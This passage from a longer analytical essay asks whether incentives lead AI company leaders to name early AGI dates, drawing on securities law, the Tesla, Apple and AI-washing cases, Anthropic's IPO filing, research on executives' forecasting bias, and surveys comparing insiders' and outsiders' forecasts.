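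Marcus argues that chief executives have learned they can make promises without facing consequences, and that Altman, Amodei and Suleyman are copying Musk, whose mastery of hype, he says, explains Tesla's share price. He also blames journalists who repeat predictions without mentioning the speaker's interests or past record. That criticism is reasonable, since readers need both facts and they are usually available.

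Marcus's evidence on capabilities has held up less well. He cited the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on real freelance projects, when AI could do 2.5 percent of the work. By November 2026 Anthropic was reporting 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. Marcus also cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said a decade ago, while working for Google, that AI would be better than radiologists within five years. The number of radiologists has kept growing. But Hinton wasn't a chief executive trying to raise money, and his mistake looks at least as much like an honest error as salesmanship.

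Leaders might keep exaggerating how soon breakthroughs will come even if the hype no longer fooled anyone. If investors knew that every leader named dates two years too early, they would add two years, and nobody would gain anything. But they would also add two years to an honest leader's date, which would make that leader's company look slower than its rivals.

*AGI Hype*, an online essay, applies the argument to policy. If AGI doesn't arrive, rules written for it will leave companies free to profit from ordinary AI, with little attention to intellectual property, transparency or concentrated power, so talking about AGI is a good bet for the industry. But the essay calls the consequences for companies "unclear" if AGI does arrive, so the argument gives a motive for naming an early date only to leaders who privately doubt it.

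A commenter on the essay who thinks AGI is imminent asked how to warn people if every warning counts as marketing. The essay accepts that incentives aren't enough to tell who is sincere, and recommends weighing research from across the field instead of relying on what companies say.

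## What does it cost an executive to be wrong about a date?

In the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, investors can sue under securities law if a false statement leads them to buy or sell shares and they lose money. Those laws give no claim to researchers who turned down another job, or legislators who dropped a bill, because they believed the same statement. An executive's legal liability for a wrong date therefore depends mostly on what investors can prove.

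### What investors have to prove

Most of these suits rely on Rule 10b-5, the general ban on fraud in the trading of shares. *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, sets out the main tests. Investors must show that the statement was false or misleading when the executive made it, and later events alone can't prove that. They must also show that the executive meant to deceive them or was extremely reckless. Under a 1995 law, their complaint must contain specific facts that make deceit at least as likely as any innocent explanation.

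The same law generally stops investors from demanding internal documents until the court has decided whether to dismiss the suit. If a chief executive told investors to expect AGI in 2028 while privately expecting it in 2033, an email giving the later date would be strong evidence, but investors would usually need to know about the email before they could make the company hand it over.

Most predictions are opinions. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court said an opinion can mislead investors if the speaker doesn't hold it or supports it with a false fact. A sincere opinion can also mislead if it leaves out something important about its basis. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful but has never consulted a lawyer. By the same reasoning, an executive who sincerely forecasts AGI by 2028 might mislead investors by not mentioning that the company's forecasting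 team expects it after 2035.

The law therefore mostly tolerates honest error and sincere optimism, and forbids overstatement. In principle it also forbids understatement, since shareholders could sue if they sold at a low price because an executive gave a falsely late date. But courts, like other outsiders, have difficulty finding out what the executive believed.

Courts also dismiss claims based on *puffery*, which is optimism so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. "We are making great progress towards AGI" would almost certainly count.

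### The safe harbour

Congress added a further protection in 1995 for *forward-looking statements*. According to the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, these include financial projections, management's plans for future products, and the assumptions behind them. The company isn't liable if it labels the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. Even without warnings, it isn't liable unless investors prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false. An executive who recklessly gives a date on a podcast can therefore escape liability.

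"We will have an automated researcher by March 2028" is a plan for a product, so it fits the definition. "Someone will build AGI by 2028" fits less clearly, because it isn't about the company's own operations, though the company's revenue projections may assume it.

The safe harbour applies only to private lawsuits, so it doesn't protect executives from action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. The statute also doesn't require executives to update a forecast, even if the date they privately expect has moved from 2028 to 2033.

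Only companies that already file public reports can use the safe harbour, and they can't use it for statements connected with an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Private companies and those going public can still use "bespeaks caution", an older defence that courts developed. This defence generally requires sufficient warnings and no intent to deceive, according to *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), a guide by the law firm Venable.

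An IPO is also when a mistake carries the most legal risk for a company. If the *registration statement*, the document a company files with the SEC before selling shares, contains a materially false statement, buyers can generally sue the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. In a letter to the SEC, the law professor Amanda Rose argued that excluding IPOs from the safe harbour harms investors by suppressing nearly all public projections by management. The exclusion does mean that buyers get the fewest forecasts when they have had the least time to get to know a company.

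Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026). It can now use the safe harbour for new forecasts, which it couldn't do while it was private or during its initial public offering. It also has many more shareholders who could sue. OpenAI is still private, and KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026) reports that Altman has ruled out a listing this year.

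### Talking while registering

A company can't offer its shares to the general public before it has publicly filed a registration statement, and the SEC may treat publicity that raises interest in the shares as an offer. One SEC rule lets private companies keep releasing ordinary factual information about their business during this time, but it doesn't cover forecasts. When Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on 1 June 2026, it published a short notice that gave neither a price nor a number of shares (Anthropic, 2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that in October the company declined to answer a columnist's questions about its filing because of these "quiet period" rules.

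Anthropic's leaders kept writing about the future of AI, however. Days after the confidential submission, Anthropic suggested in a blog post that the world might benefit from slower AI development if the company's global peers agreed, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). In a policy essay the same month, Amodei wrote that evidence of AI's "incredible power" had become undeniable. His leading example was Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview. In September, two months before the flotation, he wrote that the industry "must slow the pace", according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

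Bloomberg notes that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by saying how dangerous they are. A warning can impress investors even if its author doesn't intend it to. The quiet period evidently allowed broad public claims about how powerful AI was becoming, even while the company declined to discuss its shares.

### Tesla's dates

The best test of these rules for technology dates is the lawsuit over Tesla's self-driving software, in which investors complained about statements that Musk and Tesla made between 2019 and 2023. Claims Journal's *Tesla Defeats Investor Lawsuit Over Musk's Autopilot Marketing* (2024) reports that these included an assurance that drivers would be able to "go to sleep" in their cars by 2020.

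A federal judge dismissed the suit over Tesla's self-driving claims in September 2024. Electrek's *Elon Musk celebrates winning lawsuit over Tesla self-driving claims with embarrassing defense* quotes the order, in which the judge found some of the dates too vague for an investor to rely on. Tesla had said it was "aiming to release" the technology that year, and that it would be available "aspirationally by the end of the year". The judge ruled that these statements were puffery and that the safe harbour also protected them. Presenting a date as an aspiration rather than a forecast can therefore make a legal difference.

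The judge also rejected the argument that Tesla had lost the safe harbour because of an earlier SEC settlement. A company loses the safe harbour for three years after certain government orders against securities fraud. The settlement barred Tesla from violating a different rule and didn't have that effect, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025).

The investors revised their complaint, lost again and appealed. In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal. It held that at least four of the eight statements about dates were clearly opinions, and that the investors had not shown that Musk didn't honestly believe them. Tesla had told California regulators that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement", and a forecast made that way can be sincere even if it is badly wrong. The company had also repeatedly warned that development might take longer than planned, which made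 deceit harder to infer.

Musk had sold a large part of his available shares, but only after disclosures had corrected the earlier statements, and he needed money to buy Twitter. The court held that his financial motive wasn't enough to show deceit, even combined with the other allegations. Every leader with shares in an AI company has a similar motive, so investors would need more than that to sue over a missed AGI date. In January, Mealey's *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026) reported that the panel had refused to rehear the appeal. The ruling is therefore final unless the Supreme Court takes the case, though it isn't binding precedent.

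Doubts inside a company may not be enough for investors to win either. In an earlier case, investors sued over Tesla's 2017 goal of making 5,000 cars a week and lost, even though factory staff had suggested to Musk that the goal was unreasonable. Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla* (2021), a law firm's summary, concludes that the safe harbour can cover such goals if the company adds meaningful warnings.

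Tesla's customers have also had trouble suing as a group. In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit broke up a class action by buyers who said Tesla had deceived them about whether its cars could fully drive themselves. According to *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* (Chiem, 2026), the court found no proof that all the buyers had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware, which doesn't settle whether the statement was true.

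### Apple's late features

In June 2024 Apple previewed a version of its voice assistant, Siri, that could use personal information and understand what was on the screen. According to MacRumors' *Apple Asks Judge to Toss Fraud Claims Over Siri AI, Epic Compliance* (2026), Apple was supposed to include these features in iOS 18 and promoted them when it launched the iPhone 16. Apple delayed them in March 2025.

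Shareholders led by South Korea's National Pension Service sued Apple for fraud. In February 2026 Apple asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that there was no proof it had known in June 2024 that the Siri features would take longer (CNA, *Apple seeks dismissal of fraud lawsuit over Siri AI, Epic injunction*). If the judge reasons as the Tesla courts did, the shareholders will need evidence that executives did know.

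iPhone buyers sued separately for false advertising and unfair competition, and Apple agreed to pay $250 million. A judge gave the settlement preliminary approval in July 2026 (MacDailyNews, *$250 million Siri delay settlement approved*, 2026). Eligible owners could receive up to $95 per device (Miller, *Apple Siri settlement*, 2026). The settlement doesn't establish that Apple broke the law. The buyers had an advantage over the shareholders because California consumer laws generally don't require proof that a company meant to deceive.

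Apple had advertised specific features with a specific phone. AI companies mostly charge for models that customers can already use, and they rarely sell subscriptions by promising AGI by a certain month, so a suit like the one against Apple is a smaller threat to them. An early date might also be worth far more than the $250 million settlement. If a forecast raised the value of a $1.5 trillion company by 1 percent, its shareholders would gain $15 billion on paper, or sixty times the settlement.

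### AI washing

US authorities have been more successful against *AI washing*, or exaggerating what a company does with AI. In March 2024 the SEC announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a total of $400,000. Delphia had falsely claimed to use its clients' data in its machine learning. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which sold software that took orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had said the software removed the need for human order-takers, but staff still had to step in on most orders.

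An executive can also face criminal charges. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. They alleged he had raised more than $40 million by saying AI completed customers' purchases, when workers overseas did it by hand.

These cases all concern claims about what a product could do at the time. An investigator can compare such a claim with the company's records from the same week, and the safe harbour doesn't cover plain statements about the present. OpenAI therefore took a greater legal risk when it announced in September 2026 that it had built a research intern than when it set the target in 2025, even though the target was more likely to prove wrong. It reduced that risk by adding "according to our measurements" and choosing a definition it could defend.

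### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's registration statement of 26 October 2026 shows how an AI company describes the future when buyers of its shares can sue. It defines "Powerful AI" much as the company did in 2025, as systems that can outperform top human experts in nearly all cognitive domains (The Straits Times, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*). It predicts that such systems will "become widely available within a few years" (Engadget, *Anthropic files to go public*).

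In March 2025 Anthropic had told the White House to expect powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. The two statements are compatible, because a system could first exist in early 2027 and become widely available by 2029. But "a few years" has no agreed length, so the new forecast is much harder to prove wrong.

Legal liability alone is too simple an explanation for the vaguer date. In January 2026, months before the filing, Amodei acknowledged in *The Adolescence of Technology* that no one can predict the future with complete confidence. According to Longport, he also argued that if exponential progress continued, AI would be better than people at essentially everything within a few years at most. That timeline is about as vague as the one in the filing, though he was under no IPO rules when he wrote it. By October the period named to the White House had also begun, so the company might have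 dropped the old date for that reason, and a careful lawyer would have removed it whatever Anthropic believed.

In the filing, Anthropic is more cautious about its own business than about AI in general. KJZZ quotes the company's statement that "we believe" AI will transform every sector of the economy more than industrialisation or electricity did. This is stated as an opinion, with no date. The Los Angeles Times quotes a warning that Anthropic "cannot assure you" it will achieve its stated purpose.

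Its statements about growth show the same difference. In 2025 Amodei said in Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* that Anthropic was the fastest-growing software company in history for its size. In the filing, Anthropic warns that growth could slow. Figures in Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* imply that revenue grew by about 145 percent from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, and growth in the third quarter was 47 percent. The warning was useful, though a company would include it even if it expected growth to continue.

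Anthropic made a bolder statement about self-improving AI in an updated version of the filing. It said it might soon reach its own threshold for "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress", according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. The company had not found that any current model exceeded the threshold, but it admitted that it had been slow to notice acceleration in the past and might be again. In the original filing, Anthropic acknowledged that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

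These passages predict fast progress but present it as a danger, so liability doesn't always push a company towards later dates. A company can be as liable for leaving out a risk as for exaggerating a benefit. If it really expects rapid self-improvement, it has a legal reason to say so. About 80 of the 261 pages in the main body of Anthropic's prospectus cover risks, compared with about 38 of 277 for SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The extra pages may reflect greater danger, more cautious lawyers or both.

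### Losing credibility

Even if courts rarely punish an executive for a wrong date, listeners could give less weight to the next one. When a judge dismissed the Tesla investors' suit in 2024, Musk commented that "justice prevails". Electrek said the puffery defence should embarrass him, since he won partly because the judge thought no reasonable investor would rely on some of his claims.

Vague dates protect a reputation because they never clearly expire. After six months, critics could start checking Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 percent of code, because it had a number and a deadline. Nobody can name the month when a prediction of "within a few years" fails. So the leaders who make testable forecasts risk the most embarrassment, even if their forecasts are better than everyone else's.

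Replacing a date with a later one works almost as well. Suppose that every January from 2025 to 2035 a leader says a breakthrough is two years away, and it still hasn't happened by the end of January 2035. Nine of the predictions have failed and two are still open, but the news will mostly be about the latest one. Even listeners who remember the others need time to judge them. If two years was the correct median each time, the chance of waiting four years without a breakthrough is 1 in 4, which is not very suspicious. Over ten years the chance falls to (1/2)^5, or about 3 percent, but by then the leader may have raised all the money the company needed.

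In the past few years, AI leaders could also miss a date with unusually little damage to their reputations. Most surveyed researchers expected progress to be slower than it was, so a leader whose prediction came true a year late could still look better informed than the people who had doubted it.

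## How reliable are executives' forecasts in other industries?

In other industries, researchers have compared tens of thousands of executives' forecasts with what later happened. Most of these forecasts are about profits, because a listed company has to publish its actual profits soon afterwards. Researchers have fewer records of executives promising new technology by a certain date, but those promises are more like predictions of AI breakthroughs.

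### Forecasts of profit

Many US companies forecast their earnings per share, which is profit divided by the number of shares. In *Credibility of Management Forecasts*, Rogers and Stocken (2002) collected 955 forecasts of annual earnings that 600 firms made between 1996 and 2000, on average 191 days before the year ended. They expected managers to bias a forecast when they had a motive and when investors would find the bias hard to detect. They measured this difficulty by combining five signs of unpredictable earnings, such as how much outside analysts disagreed.

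Rogers and Stocken tested two motives for biased forecasts. Managers of a firm near bankruptcy have a reason to forecast too high, because they want investors to keep them on. Managers in an industry that a few firms dominate have a reason to forecast too low, because they want to discourage new competitors. Both biases appeared where earnings were hard to predict, and neither was likely to be due to chance. The full statistical model, which also included factors such as how far in advance the forecast was made, explained 27 percent of the variation in forecast errors. The version they published in 2005 also examines lawsuits and managers' trading in their own firms' shares.

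Investors corrected for some of this. When a forecast was higher than analysts had expected, the share price rose less if the firm's circumstances suggested exaggeration. Forecasts that were lower than expected were also too optimistic, but investors took them at face value at first and seem to have noticed the bias only over the following six weeks. On average, both kinds of forecast were too high by between 1.5 and 2 percent of the share price, which is about a third of the year's profit for a share that costs 20 times its annual earnings.

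Executives with a motive to bias their forecasts don't always do so. Rogers and Stocken cite an earlier study that found no average bias in the forecasts of firms about to raise money, when the threat of a lawsuit is severe. This counts against the assumption that fundraising must make AI leaders exaggerate. But the threat of a lawsuit may restrain AI leaders less, because a shareholder can show within a year that an earnings forecast was wrong, while it may take a decade to show that a predicted date for AGI was wrong.

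### Overconfident chief executives

Some executives make forecasts that are too high because they believe them. In *CEO Overconfidence and Management Forecasting*, Hribar and Yang (2016) looked for such executives using stock options, which give an executive the right to buy the company's shares at a fixed price. An executive who could cash in valuable options but keeps them is betting personal wealth on the company. They classed chief executives as overconfident if, at least twice, they held such options when the share price was at least 67 percent above the fixed price.

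A study of 28,211 forecasts of annual earnings from 2001 to 2010 found that overconfident chief executives missed their own forecasts more often than others did. They also gave narrower ranges, as if they thought they could predict earnings more precisely. Forecast ranges were wider when the risk of lawsuits was high, and the narrowing linked to overconfidence was about two-fifths as large as that widening.

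A second measure, based on how often the press called an executive confident or cautious, gave similar results. However, the two measures were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina (2020), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, used detailed personality assessments to examine the options measure and found that the executives it classed as overconfident tended to have lower general ability. Some of the extra misses may therefore be honest errors by weaker forecasters. Even so, it is hard to accuse executives of lying about a forecast when they stand to lose their own money if it is wrong.

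### Setting a target low enough to beat

Executives also forecast less than they expect. Companies usually give quarterly earnings as a range, such as 90 cents to a dollar a share. If managers put their real expectation in the middle, results should land above the range about as often as below it. Ciconte, Kirk and Tucker (2013), in *Does the midpoint of range earnings forecasts represent managers' expectations?*, checked 30,106 of these ranges:

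| Period | Result above the range | Result below the range |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2001 | 21.5% | 15.4% |
| 2002–2010 | 45.7% | 13.1% |

They attribute this to investors, who had begun to reward companies for beating analysts' expectations and punish them for falling short. Regulators had also stopped managers from guiding analysts in private, so managers had to lower expectations in public.

Naturally cautious managers could produce the same pattern, so Ciconte and colleagues looked at 4,093 cases in which a firm gave at least two forecast ranges for the same quarter. The last range, given about 45 days before the results, was too low more often than the first, given about 110 days before. A manager's temperament is unlikely to change in two months, but the pressure to beat expectations grows as the announcement approaches. Analysts hardly corrected for the bias, but investors did better.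 Share prices moved as though investors took the top of the range as the real forecast.

Personal gain may play a part. *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki, 2004) examined analysts' forecasts from the mid-1980s to 2001. Analysts' final forecasts were too low 66 percent of the time when a firm's insiders were net sellers of its shares after the results, and 54 percent of the time when they were not. Managers may have talked expectations down so that they could sell after a pleasant surprise, or they may have decided to sell because a surprise had raised the price.

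Managers tend to follow unusually good earnings with a forecast that is too pessimistic, which makes the next target easier to meet, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Managers Bias Earnings Forecasts in Response to Current Earnings Surprises?* (2019). Chicago Booth's *How to Listen for the Hidden Data in Earnings Calls* reports that analysts help them by leaving good news out of quarterly forecasts while raising their share price targets.

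Executives' forecasts can be too optimistic for the year but too pessimistic for the quarter. An AI leader has similar reasons to predict an early date for AGI but a late one for a product launching next month.

### Self-driving cars

Promises about self-driving cars had dates but no auditors. Some of the best known are:

| Who and when | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012 | Ordinary people will ride in self-driving cars within five years | Google's sister company Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020 |
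| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2015 | Complete autonomy within two years | Customers' cars still needed supervision in September 2026 |
| Ford, 2016 | A taxi service using cars without steering wheels by 2021 | Ford's self-driving partner, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
| Elon Musk, 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla missed the date |
| Elon Musk, 2025 | Unsupervised driving in Texas that year | A taxi service began in June with staff in the cars, and later ran without them |

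Electrek lists Musk's self-driving promises from 2015 and 2016, and *Elon Musk praises the 'exponential improvement' he's seeing in Tesla's full self-driving* (Hetzner, 2025) reports his promise about Texas. By June 2026, he had been missing his self-driving dates for about a decade, according to CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk's Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* (2026). *How Elon Musk's Promises for Self-Driving, AI and Robots Clashed With Reality* (Wayt, 2025) reports that he also missed deadlines for robot manufacturing and AI models in 2025.

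Musk's 2015 forecast of full autonomy missed because the technology came late, not because regulators were slow. He told Fortune (2015) that by full autonomy he meant a car less likely to have an accident than a human driver. He expected regulators to take another year to approve it, and five years or more in some places, so his forecast did not include the time needed for approval.

By October 2026, Tesla's taxis had driven more than 3.3 million miles without supervision, so Musk was right that Tesla could build such a system. But he had expected a car that could drive itself anywhere in two years, and eleven years later the taxis run only in certain cities. Brin expected to wait five years but waited eight, for a service that started in part of one city. These promises are famous, and people tend to remember the ones that failed, so these examples don't show how often such promises fail.

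### Cultured meat and fusion

*Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic* (Dullaghan, 2021) collects 273 public predictions about meat that companies grow from animal cells, most of them made by producers and a handful of researchers. Of the 90 predictions that could be judged by January 2022, ten were right and the other 80 had all predicted faster progress than occurred.

Even the ten correct predictions make the forecasters look more accurate than they were. The first product sold was a chicken nugget, which the company sold at a loss at a private club in Singapore in December 2020. Several of the correct predictions said only that a product was "at least" two or three years away, so they would also have been correct if it had taken twenty years. Another was made by the company that sold the nugget, in the week of the sale.

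If each of the 90 predictions had had a 50% chance of coming true, about 45 should have done so, though one shared mistake about how hard it is to grow meat cheaply could have caused nearly all the misses. A former cultured-meat scientist who commented on the tally thought the technical problems were far harder than most people knew or would admit.

Dullaghan warns that the sample is probably not representative and that many predictions were too vague to judge with confidence. The futurist Anders Sandberg suggested that pessimists rarely publish a date because they think the technology is impossible or irrelevant, or that their estimates are too uncertain to state. Other commenters suggested that the optimism came from wishful thinking, since many people in the field see factory farming as a moral catastrophe, and from the need to attract money and staff. The count can't separate these causes,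 but it does show that the industry's dates were nearly always too early.

The evidence on private fusion companies, which hope to generate power by joining atomic nuclei, comes from a few well-known cases. In 2014 the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin said it could have a prototype of a small reactor in five years, but it had none in 2019. In 2021 Helion, a start-up in which Sam Altman is a major investor, said that by 2024 its next machine would generate more electricity than it used. The machine only began operating at the end of 2024.

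Helion has also signed a contract to supply Microsoft with fusion power from 2028, with financial penalties if it fails. The penalties make that date more informative than one given in an interview. The contract is still weak evidence that the plant will work, since a start-up may risk a penalty to win a famous customer.

### How Flyvbjerg separates hope from deception

Bent Flyvbjerg's work on construction is the best-known research on why promoters are too optimistic. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* covers 258 transport projects worth $90 billion. Costs exceeded the estimates in almost nine out of ten projects, and by 28 percent on average.

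Flyvbjerg and his co-authors considered technical, economic, psychological and political explanations. They ruled out poor data and honest mistakes because these should have left about as many projects under budget as over it. They also ruled out optimism because planners hadn't learned from their overruns. The remaining explanation was *strategic misrepresentation*, in which promoters deliberately give a low figure to get a project approved.

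His *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) says that optimism explains more when political and organisational pressure on the forecaster is low, and misrepresentation explains more when it is high.

More direct evidence comes from asking the forecasters themselves. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) cites two studies, one British and one American, in which forecasters talked about misrepresentation. According to *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), forecasters didn't name optimism as a main cause when researchers asked them why estimates were wrong. Flyvbjerg concedes there that they might be unaware of their own optimism.

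His argument works by elimination, so it depends on his list of explanations being complete. Choosing the lowest estimate can also produce overruns, even when nobody is biased. Suppose five projects will each cost $100 million, and honest planners estimate $80, $90, $100, $110 and $120 million. The estimates are right on average, but a government that picks the project with the lowest one will pay 25 percent more than it expected. Investors who choose the AI company with the earliest date may be disappointed for the same reason, even if every founder is sincere.

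### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a large ten-year AI programme to build "fifth generation" computers. Its planners hoped for machines that could reason from stored knowledge, converse in ordinary language and translate. They relied on logic programming, in which a computer draws conclusions from facts and rules, and on many processors working in parallel.

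The institute built working parallel machines, but when the programme ended in 1992 they could not do most of what the planners had hoped. By then, ordinary commercial computers had become so fast that there was little demand for specialised ones.

The ten-year date also helped raise money abroad. In a 1983 book, the American AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that the United States could lose its lead in computing to Japan. The United States and Britain started large computing programmes that year, partly in response. Researchers there could gain funding from Japan's date whether or not they expected Japan to meet it. The date began as a target for the Japanese programme, but foreign governments had reason to treat it as a forecast.

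This shows that public money can depend on a predicted date years before anyone can check it. It doesn't show that the planners misled anyone. They may have believed in the technology, and a government can reasonably fund research that will probably fail.

### Which of these cases resemble AI companies?

Fusion and cultured-meat start-ups are the most similar to AI companies. They too need outside money for years before the technology they promise exists, and their founders often joined the field because they expected it to succeed. The comparison is weaker for the leading AI companies of 2026, which already earn billions from products that work. Anthropic can still sell Claude if it misses a date for powerful AI, whereas a cultured-meat company may have nothing to sell if it misses its date.

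Earnings forecasts offer far better data, but they are much easier to check than AI timelines. Auditors examine a company's annual accounts, and accounting rules limit what counts as profit. Managers still have some room to adjust reported earnings, and Rogers and Stocken cite evidence that some do so to match an earlier forecast. AI companies have more room because they can also choose how to define the milestone, as OpenAI did for its research intern.

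Construction planners also know more about the work ahead than people forecasting AI breakthroughs do. A railway has a design, a list of tasks and hundreds of earlier railways to compare it with, so a planner who ignores the usual overrun has little excuse. A breakthrough depends on an idea that no one has had yet, so nobody can list the steps to it. A missed breakthrough date is therefore weaker evidence of deception than a railway overrun, even when the pressure to exaggerate is the same.

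The errors also differ in direction. None of the 80 failed predictions about cultured meat was too pessimistic, but OpenAI's forecast that significant discoveries would start in 2028 was too pessimistic. Moving that date back because start-ups are usually late would have made the forecast less accurate. Deciding whether to group AI leaders with those start-ups is another example of the reference-class problem.

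## Is there evidence that incentives change what AI leaders say?

Managers in other industries bias their forecasts when they have a motive and investors can't easily catch them. Researchers could show this because they had thousands of forecasts to compare with published results. Leaders of AI companies have named far fewer dates, and most of their long-range dates haven't arrived yet. Evidence about their incentives therefore has to come from indirect comparisons, such as between the forecasts of people with and without a stake, or between what leaders say and what their companies spend.

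### Insiders and outsiders

If AI leaders exaggerate how soon breakthroughs will come, they should name earlier dates than people who know as much about AI but have nothing to gain. Such people are hard to find because many of those who know most about AI work for AI companies, and many joined the field out of enthusiasm for it.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* compares predictions made before the current AI boom, drawn from a collection known as the MIRI dataset. The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about twenty years sooner than the median AI researcher outside that subfield. An AI Impacts comparison for 2015 put the gap at anywhere from five years to at least sixty. Like founders, AGI researchers may have chosen their work because they already expected AGI soon, which would make their dates early even if they were all candid. AI Impacts treats twenty years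 as roughly the most that this selection could account for. Greater expertise, wishful thinking or self-interest could also explain some of the gap. The samples were tiny, with only 13 statements from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers since 2000.

Comparing public statements with surveys comes closer to testing incentives. Most survey respondents are anonymous, so naming an early date doesn't help their employer. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* estimates very roughly that the median public statement was less than a decade earlier than the median survey answer. Exaggeration may explain some of that gap, but so may differences in who speaks publicly. Suppose ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Only those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, so anyone who collects predictions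 from these books will find only early ones. Collectors can add to this bias. The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the MIRI dataset counted Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction but not Kapor's.

Newer surveys have found little difference between employers. For the 2023 round of ESPAI, Grace and colleagues compared 369 respondents with 589 people who hadn't replied. Industry researchers were only 61 percent as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, which would have made the survey's dates too late if industry researchers expected AI much sooner than academics did. But the only difference in dates that the team reported was that respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years sooner than everyone else. That difference has no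 obvious connection with money, so a gap of a decade between two groups isn't enough to show a financial motive. The check was also coarse, because "industry" includes a bank's machine-learning team as well as OpenAI, and a difference of several years could easily go undetected in a sample of a few hundred people.

*Introducing LEAP* likewise reports no systematic differences between industry professionals, computer scientists, economists and policy specialists. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 27 research and engineering staff from frontier model developers and well-funded start-ups, along with 25 AI policy researchers, 69 economists, superforecasters and members of the public. Everyone gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and every group thought rapid progress the least likely, with an average of 14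 percent among economists and 12.6 percent among superforecasters. Opinions varied much more within groups than between them. The middle half of the AI experts gave slow progress a probability between 16.5 and 60 percent. However, most of the published results combine company staff with policy researchers, which could hide a difference between the two.

Company staff in these surveys therefore seem to expect roughly what outside experts do. Anthropic's staff may be an exception, but the survey that found them so optimistic compared them only with the general public. Company leaders expect much faster progress than the panels do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with 2050 as the median year if they do. The paper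 defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. In 2025 Amodei thought something similar was quite likely by 2028.

The two-decade gap suggests overstatement only if the panel is right, and LEAP's earlier forecasts of AI's abilities were mostly too low. In the new survey, the median expert expected METR's time horizon at 80 percent success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed in May, METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

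80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by a nonprofit that gives career advice, makes a more useful comparison, because it includes people who follow AI closely without running a company:

| Group | Date of forecast | 25 percent chance of AGI by |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies | January 2025 | 2026 |
| Metaculus forecasters | January 2025 | 2027 |
| Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters interested in AI | 2023 | about 2029 |
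| Published AI researchers | 2023 | about 2032 |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 2022 | 2047 |

The Metaculus forecasters expected AGI only a year later than the leaders did. The definitions differ, and the leaders' was unclear, but people with no company to promote evidently expected AGI soon too. 80,000 Hours thinks Metaculus attracts people unusually interested in AI, which is the same kind of selection that affects founders.

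But the groups aren't fully independent. Outsiders hear what leaders say, and some LEAP panellists raised their forecasts for a Millennium problem because of a remark by the head of Google DeepMind. Sarma and colleagues add that some people who bet on AI timelines hold stakes in AI companies and may want to move the market price. If leaders exaggerated and outsiders partly believed them, the gap between the groups would be smaller than the exaggeration.

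Leaders might also name earlier dates because they know more. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, guesses that joining a frontier company would be about as useful to him as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and says the company staff he has asked tend to agree. He was estimating the information's value for safety work. He is also unusually well connected, so most outsiders are probably further behind than he is. Insiders have sometimes been further ahead. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its first reasoning model secret for about ten months. But ChatGPT's success surprised even the people who had built it.

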